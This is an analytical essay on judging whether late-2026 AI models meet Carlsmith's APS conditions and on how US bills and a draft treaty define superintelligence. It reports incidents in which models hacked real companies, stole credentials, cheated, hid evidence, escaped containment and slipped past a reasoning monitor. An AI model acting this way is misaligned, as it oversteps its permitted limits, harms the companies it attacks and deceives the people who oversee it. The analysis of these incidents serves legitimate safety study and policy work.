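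METR noticed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, but did not score this awareness. An accident provided a more revealing test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public repository, obtained login details as a result, and used them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

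Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could tell a real system from a simulated one. It took each response the model had received from a system during the incident and showed it to a fresh copy of the model, without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of these responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said this in about 1% of cases. In the rest, it described the response as part of the simulation or didn't address whether the system was real.

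Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When one decision point included stronger signs that the system was real, the model said it might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the share of runs in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at around 45%. Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet reliably made the model abandon its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

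Mythos 5 therefore looks highly aware when tested on one piece of evidence at a time, but barely aware judging by what it wrote during the incident. Strategic awareness requires a system to use what it knows when it plans, so good answers to isolated questions are not enough. The answers also depend on the apparent audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of cases when Anthropic asked it directly, and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

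Other models went wrong in different ways. An internal research model tried to check whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped its attack once it realised its mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. A single awareness score would hide these differences. Opus 4.7 would probably score highest of the three, even though it attacked a company that it knew was real.

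### AI research, hacking and persuasion

Carlsmith's remaining condition is that a system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power. AI research is one of the most closely studied of these. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a November update to METR's tests, which added longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgement. It concludes that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR's rating of models at test design had risen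 in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

Another approach is to measure how much AI speeds up a company's research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as over the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

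Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers themselves. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Her reasoning goes like this:

- A model's ability depends on both computing power and algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
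- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become about $2^2 = 4$ to $3^2 = 9$ times as productive.
- The easiest improvements come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more. She guesses that researchers now need to be about ten times as productive.

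Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. These figures are rough, and Cotra says the true number could be much higher or lower. They also measure people and AI working together. An AI that makes a good researcher ten times as productive might still do worse research alone than that person does, and then it would not clearly "outperform the best humans" at research.

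The incidents are in one way better evidence of hacking ability than a benchmark, because the models faced real systems. But Anthropic believes that all 15 computers that installed the malicious package belonged to security firms, which install new packages in isolation to check them for threats. Breaking into one firm that leaked its login details does not show that a model is better than the best human hackers.

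Persuasion is harder to test realistically. Researchers can measure how much a conversation with an AI changes what volunteers say about a tax policy. Getting an official to hand over a password is a different task, and testing it realistically would mean deceiving people who had something to lose. A model could satisfy Carlsmith's condition without being persuasive, though, since exceptional skill at AI research or hacking would be enough.

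### Company thresholds

The leading developers have published safety policies that name capabilities they will watch for. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quote Google DeepMind's policy in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. The table gives a key phrase for each of three companies and a question it leaves open.

| Company | Key phrase | What remains open |
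|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" | How fast would progress have been without AI? |
| OpenAI | "Critical" capability for AI self-improvement | How much human help can remain before research counts as fully automated? |
| Google DeepMind | potential to "undermine human control" | How much control do people have to lose, and over what? |

Anthropic's threshold is the most precise because it includes a number. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version has two conditions. The overall capabilities of Anthropic's models must be improving, or the company must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The automation of AI research must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration.

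In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company already has. An estimate of about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3, is too uncertain to settle the question. Mowshowitz reports a speed-up of about 1.9 on an index of test scores that includes unreleased models, which is just under the threshold. Using the period before October 2025 as the baseline understates the speed-up if AI was already helping then, and overstates it if the fastest sustained rate before AI helped was above the average for that period.

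METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold and would not make fully automated AI research possible. Because METR considered the time horizon too uncertain, it relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This approach is reasonable for a model well below a threshold, but it would not work for one close to it.

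People therefore disagree about where each dangerous capability begins, much as they disagree about where superintelligence begins. Separating the capabilities still helps, because METR and Anthropic can at least argue about a measured rate of progress.

### Why the scores do not add up

Even with an accurate score for every capability, testers would still need to know which capabilities an AI must have, and how much of each, before people could lose control of it. Stix and colleagues reviewed definitions of loss of control and found no agreement on this. Some definitions imply that people could lose control once AI is more intelligent than humans, while others refer to superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

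*The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends starting with what people can already control: where they use an AI, what tools and resources it can reach, and what they authorise it to do. Stix and colleagues recommend this because researchers understand so little about how an AI's abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. They do not try to settle how capabilities combine or at what levels they become critical. A bank, for example, could limit an AI's access to its payment system without waiting for agreement on a threshold for planning ability.

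Even if testers agreed on a list of capabilities, separate scores would not show whether a model uses them together. Suppose that in 100 test situations a model plans well in 60 and understands in 50 that people could shut it down. To resist shutdown deliberately, it has to do both in the same situation. The overlap could be as small as 10 situations or as large as 50, so two models with identical scores could differ fivefold in how often they do both. Testers could measure the overlap directly, but with ten capabilities they would already have 45 pairs and 120 groups of three to test.

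In Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the limits of the exercise was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three more turns of its own activity followed the reminder. Someone who had separately tested whether the model followed instructions in short exchanges and whether it could work for many hours might well have expected it to keep to its instructions during long work.

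Risk also depends on what an AI is inclined to do and how well people supervise it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers a developer's record of misbehaviour by its models, whether AIs inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up research. A highly capable model could therefore get a lower risk rating than a weaker one if its developer watched it much more closely.

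### What a failed test can miss

If a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found a way to bring it out. They may have given it unsuitable tools or too little computing time, or the task may be broken. The model could also refuse the task or fail on purpose. METR tries different tools on a separate small set of tasks before the main test, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough computing time.

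Chance matters as well. If a model has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task, the probability that it fails six times in a row is

$$0.99^{6} \approx 94\%$$

If an AI system had a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task, testers who had it try once would nearly always conclude that it couldn't do the task. But if a million copies each tried once, about 10,000 would succeed. Testers would need to see about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the chance was below 1%.

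Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour as serious as these incidents. None of the tests combined mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real with a task that could not be solved within its permitted limits. Anthropic later simulated that situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The lower rate suggests progress, but nobody knows how often these models would take such actions on the real internet.

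A model's reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor it. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Another monitor, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR took some comfort from OpenAI noticing and reporting it. METR says it might become *more* concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned not to get caught.

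Success is usually stronger evidence than failure, since a model that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can. However, Sarma and colleagues note that test questions often end up in training data, so a model may have seen the answers, and that leading benchmarks often become too easy to be useful within two years. Failure can be evidence too. If several independent teams with good tools and plenty of time all failed to get a model to do something, it probably lacked the ability, at least until somebody improved the tools.

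### Whether current models are APS systems

The table compares Carlsmith's three conditions with the evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

| Condition | Evidence that models meet it | Evidence that they do not | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | Solutions to famous open problems in mathematics; AI research at Anthropic going about twice as fast, probably mostly because of AI | No useful designs for new AI tests; no proof of superiority over the best hackers | Probably met for some research tasks, uncertain for hacking and persuasion |
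| Agentic planning | Break-ins that took 10 to 34 hours of work, with new approaches when earlier ones failed | Reliability on ordinary office work may extend to only about ten minutes | Met, at least for goals that people set |
| Strategic awareness | Recognition of real systems in 79% of isolated cases; an incident at OpenAI in which a model tried to get another copy to hide evidence of misbehaviour | Little use of that recognition during the break-ins; no agreed test of whether models understand power | Partly met |

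On a lenient reading of Carlsmith's definition, the strongest models are already APS systems, since they surpass people at some important research tasks, carry out long plans, and know a good deal about their own situation. They do not qualify on a strict reading, because a proof about fluids brings little power by itself and nobody has shown that models regularly use an accurate picture of power when they plan. The lenient reading seems closer to Carlsmith's wording, which requires only "some set" of tasks and "reasonable accuracy", though strategic awareness is the condition most open to dispute.

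If they do qualify, it does not follow that they could take over, since Carlsmith drew his conditions widely on purpose. Still, his first premise, that building APS systems will become possible and affordable by 2070, would already be true. Replacing his 65% for that premise with 100%, and leaving the others alone, raises the total from about 5% to

$$0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 8\%$$

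Carlsmith's later premises cover everything that happens up to 2070, including the use of far more capable systems, so this figure is not the chance that today's models cause a catastrophe. He might well change his probabilities for those premises too if he were starting from today's models.

The incidents also give some idea of how a weak APS system goes wrong. Mythos 5 looked for money to get a phone number, which it needed to open an account for its plan. In Carlsmith's terms, that is a very small case of seeking power as a means to an end. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models sought money or access for anything beyond the exercise, worked with other AIs, or tried to hide what they had done. The harm came from models that pursued an assigned task recklessly and explained away the evidence that they should stop. None of them was superintelligent on any definition, and the harm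 was far less than the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

Once ordinary commercial models meet or nearly meet the APS conditions, those conditions no longer help much to identify which systems need the strictest precautions. Banning every APS system might outlaw products that companies already sell. But if a law applied only after superintelligence had been proven, it would not have covered any of the models that broke into companies.

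## Superintelligence as defined in draft laws

A law on superintelligence needs a clearer boundary than an argument about its risks does, because a court has to decide whether a particular system falls inside it. Two bills in the US Congress draw that boundary in different places. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which would set up a government testing program for the most heavily trained AI systems. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (S. 5493), which would outlaw superintelligence permanently.

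Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies support the second bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

| | Hawley–Blumenthal | Sanders–Casar |
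|---|---|---|
| Conditions for superintelligence | All of three | Either of two |
| Ability | Matches or exceeds humans in most domains or tasks | Exceeds humans in most domains or tasks |
| Autonomy | Works alone for long stretches towards broad objectives | No separate condition |
| Self-modification | Could change itself in ways that evade control | One of six "precursor" traits, each enough for a ban |
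| Danger | Poses "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity" | Can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
| Training compute that matters | More than 10²⁶ operations, for testing | 10²⁵ operations or more, for a pause |
| Penalty | Fine of at least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison |

### A definition that triggers no duties

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, a superintelligent system must have a certain level of ability and two other properties, or be easy to modify so that it has all three. The bill does not specify how long a "long stretch" of work is or which humans to compare the system with.

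The third characteristic covers AI with the potential to modify itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", and then adds the phrase about risks to humanity, which makes danger part of the definition. One purpose of the testing program is to help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent or threaten humanity's existence. If posing such risks is a condition, officials can't classify a system as superintelligent until they have decided that it is dangerous, and a system that regularly rewrote itself but stayed harmless would never qualify. A court might instead treat the phrase as a general description of such systems, although American judges usually try to give every phrase in a statute some effect.

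This flaw matters little, because companies' duties don't depend on the definition. They apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers would have to take part in the program, run by the Department of Energy, and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. They would be fined for refusing, or for releasing a system without complying. The definition of superintelligence affects only what the department studies and reports to Congress, including options as drastic as nationalisation if superintelligence seems likely to arise.

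Other terms in the bill are even looser. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500 arguably qualifies. Because the program only collects data on the likelihood of such incidents, the broad definition would probably just clutter its database.

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a short assessment that gives its author's own views, calls the bill "a big step in the right direction" but identifies a more serious gap. Developers would not have to disclose anything before training a system or using it internally. The bill counts a system as deployed only when people outside the company get access, so a company could run its most capable model in-house for months before disclosing anything.

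The text leaves some doubt about whether the department could demand information before training ends. It counts anyone who takes steps to start a large enough training run as a developer with duties, which might allow early demands. But it defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a half-trained model may not have reached that number. Even if the department could demand information early, officials would have to know what to ask for.

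### Either of two conditions, or any of six traits

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their summary of 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. The bill they introduced later that month refers to a system that beats human performance in "most" domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

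The difference between the two wordings could decide a court case. Suppose a court used a list of 100 tasks, and a model beat people at 40 of them and equalled them at another 20. The model would be illegal under the first wording, because it matches or exceeds people at 60 tasks, which is surely a broad range. It would be legal under the second, because it beats them at fewer than half. The first wording also sets the threshold for "superintelligence" at or below what most researchers call AGI.

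The alternative condition, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, is defined by an outcome, so whether a system meets it depends on the world's defences as well as on the system. The September summary broadened it to include "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Overthrowing a government is fairly easy to recognise, but "undermining" might include the work of a program that wrote convincing lies about an election.

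The bill's widest provision bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the main published criticism of the bill, explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of six listed traits. These include the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

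This is a property-based definition in which each property is enough by itself, and so it reaches much further than Carlsmith's, which requires three together. Suppose that a court has an even chance of finding that a system meets any one condition, and that the findings are independent. The chance that it meets all three Hawley–Blumenthal conditions is 0.5³, or 12.5%. The chance that it meets at least one of the two main Sanders–Casar conditions is 1 − 0.5², or 75%. Even if the chance for each of the six precursor traits were only 20%, the chance of finding at least one would be

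$$1 - 0.8^{6} \approx 74\%$$

In practice, findings about different capabilities would not be independent, since a model good at hacking is often good at AI research too. Even so, each item a legislator adds to a list of alternatives makes the definition cover more systems, while each item added to a list of joint requirements makes it cover fewer.

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already use. It cites the sponsors' September press release, which described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to hack into computers by circumventing restrictions. The bill bans the capacity to "greatly" accelerate research, and people could argue about whether the doubling that METR found at Anthropic meets that standard. But the bill also bans the capacity to "automate" research, without a qualifier like "greatly".

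The sponsors might not regard the coverage of present systems as a mistake. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presented recent break-ins by AI systems as a reason to act at once, and Sanders said companies should not be allowed to make these products more advanced. If the aim is to stop at roughly the present level, a ban that covers present systems does what the sponsors want, but its name is misleading, since most people would not expect a ban on superintelligence to cover products they already use. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs.

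A narrower approach names one capability and leaves superintelligence undefined. Rep. George Whitesides's Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would track how well the most capable systems can do AI research on their own (*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Casar has also talked of a "skinny bill" in the next Congress on AI that builds better AI. Reason points out that his current bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

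### Training compute as a stand-in

Both bills also use a number. *Training compute* is the total count of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that computers carry out while training a model. For a typical language model, a good estimate is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training. The six consists of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

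$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

The Sanders–Casar pause would therefore cover a new model of that size, while the Hawley–Blumenthal duties would not.

Lawmakers like the threshold of 10²⁶ operations because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. The threshold also spares small companies and universities. If a chip carries out 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, so few organisations could cross the threshold by accident.

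President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10²⁶ operations as a trigger for reporting. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise, and the European Commission can add models below that level. This is a sensible way to use a stand-in because people can correct misclassifications in both directions.

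A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse measure of a model's abilities as training methods improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill would have needed about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later, and would need fewer than 10²⁵ after a little over two years. A model with the same abilities would then fall below both bills' thresholds. Spending on chips also keeps growing, so the same thresholds would cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier.

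The Hawley–Blumenthal bill includes a slow process for updating its definition of an advanced system. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

A model that reasons for an hour before answering can often solve problems it would get wrong if it answered immediately, but this extra computing at run time does not add to its training total. A company could also use a large model to write training material for a small one, which would pass on much of the large model's ability. The Hawley–Blumenthal threshold refers to computing power used to train a system, but the bill's definition of "computing power" also includes the resources used to run one. It is therefore unclear whether a court would count the large model's work towards the small model's total, and a developer near the threshold would have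 to guess.

### Three systems under both bills

The table applies each provision to a frontier model of late 2026, a narrow scientific model, and a large team of agents. An example of the narrow model is ESM3, a protein-design model from 2024 that took about 10²⁴ operations to train. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a real case of the team of agents, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating and coordination.

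| Provision | Frontier model | Narrow scientific model | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing duties | Very probably covered | Not covered | Covered only if the underlying model is |
| Hawley–Blumenthal definition of superintelligence | Court would have to guess | Not covered | Court would have to guess |
| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | Court would have to guess | Not covered | Court would have to guess |
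| Sanders–Casar ban on precursor traits | Probably covered | Depends on its help with weapons | Probably covered |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Covered | Not covered | Covered only if the underlying model is |

Compute is a convenient test for the frontier model because the testing duties depend only on whether training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and the developer has the records. Under either definition of superintelligence, lawyers would have to agree on what the domains or tasks are before they could say what "most" of them means. A jury would then have to weigh the model's famous proofs against its unreliable office work.

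A protein-design model is nowhere near superintelligence, but it could still violate the Sanders–Casar law. If a biologist can use it to stabilize a vaccine protein, someone else might be able to use it to stabilize a toxin. Whether that counts as "uplift" for a biological weapon probably depends on how much the model adds to what a skilled person could do anyway. Expert witnesses could give useful answers, but they might well disagree. The compute thresholds would not cover this model, even if it were the most dangerous of the three.

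Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the team of agents might be a superintelligence without being a "system". The bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", which suggests that a thousand copies of one model don't make a new system. However, it defines superintelligence as "artificial intelligence" with the three characteristics, and artificial intelligence as a *technology*, which could include a whole team. Copying a model adds nothing to its training compute, so neither threshold would distinguish one agent from a million.

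The precursor ban deals better with the team of agents. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break OpenAI's restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The ban's list of traits includes both hacking and deceiving people. If a single agent had both traits, a court would not need to decide whether a thousand agents were one system.

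### What vagueness costs when the penalty is prison

Under the US Constitution, a criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and must not leave police, prosecutors and judges to decide for themselves what the rule is. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that raised some prison terms to at least 15 years. The provision depended on whether an offender's earlier crimes were of a kind that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The Court found that judges had no reliable way to estimate that risk. It also held that a provision can be unconstitutionally vague even if it clearly covers some conduct.

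Clear cases may therefore be enough for an argument about superintelligence, but not for a criminal statute. "Could lead to superintelligence" looks vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, since almost any improvement in AI could eventually do so. The specific traits are easier to defend. The clause struck down in *Johnson* required judges to imagine the typical version of a crime, but the Court had no general objection to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did. A jury deciding whether a model can hack into computers would at least be able to examine that model.

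Sanders and Casar say that the 20-year maximum is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". It is easier for someone to tell that they are committing the nuclear crime, because inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is without first choosing a set of tasks, as they would have to do to test for superintelligence.

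Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations, not just intentional ones. In American law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An engineer who suspects that a new model might have a precursor trait, and can't find out where its legal boundary lies, might take such a risk by continuing to work. Combining vague terms with a recklessness standard therefore makes the law broader than either would alone. A cautious company would stay well clear of the boundary, which supporters of the bill may welcome, but so would a safety laboratory that wanted to train a small deceptive model to study deception.

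According to Roll Call, the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. Reserving prison for developers who go ahead without approval or defy a written order would keep the strong penalty and remove much of the unfairness. Officials would make the difficult judgement first, so developers would not have to learn what "greatly accelerate" means from a guilty verdict. Officials could still judge badly, but a company could challenge them in court.

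The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a clear trigger, but its minimum penalty of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, which a company spending tens of billions on AI could afford. A court could impose more.

### A petition and a treaty

People who want to stop superintelligence choose their wording to suit each document's purpose. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence "safely and controllably".

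This definition sets a much higher bar than either bill, since the AI must outperform "all humans" rather than unspecified ones, and on "essentially all" tasks rather than most. A short, demanding definition suits a petition, because people who disagree about whether danger begins at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations can all sign a sentence about AI that outperforms everyone. Misreading it also carries no criminal penalty. But developers cannot use the statement to determine when to stop, and a company could support it while building a system just short of the description. Critics of such campaigns have asked them to name the thresholds and precursor capabilities they want governments to prohibit. Some campaigners answer that they want development to halt at today's level, which is easier to apply.

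MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes superintelligence in similar terms, as AI "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", and would postpone its development, potentially for decades. But its central restriction is a training compute limit of 10²⁴ operations, backed by tracking AI chips. This limit is a hundredth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold and well below the compute used to train Llama 3.1.

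The United States and China would not trust each other's word that a secret project was still below superintelligence, and a treaty that waited for proof would come too late. Inspectors can count chips and look for the electricity supply that a large data centre needs. Setting the limit far below the level expected to be dangerous leaves room for error, but would also ban many harmless models. Sanders had already proposed an even cruder physical stand-in for superintelligence in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards on AI.

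A compute limit alone would fail as algorithms improved, so the draft treaty also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer. Enforcing this restriction requires deciding which research would do that. Inspectors can't count discoveries the way they count chips, and a paper on training small models with less compute might help a hospital as well as a secret project to build superintelligence.
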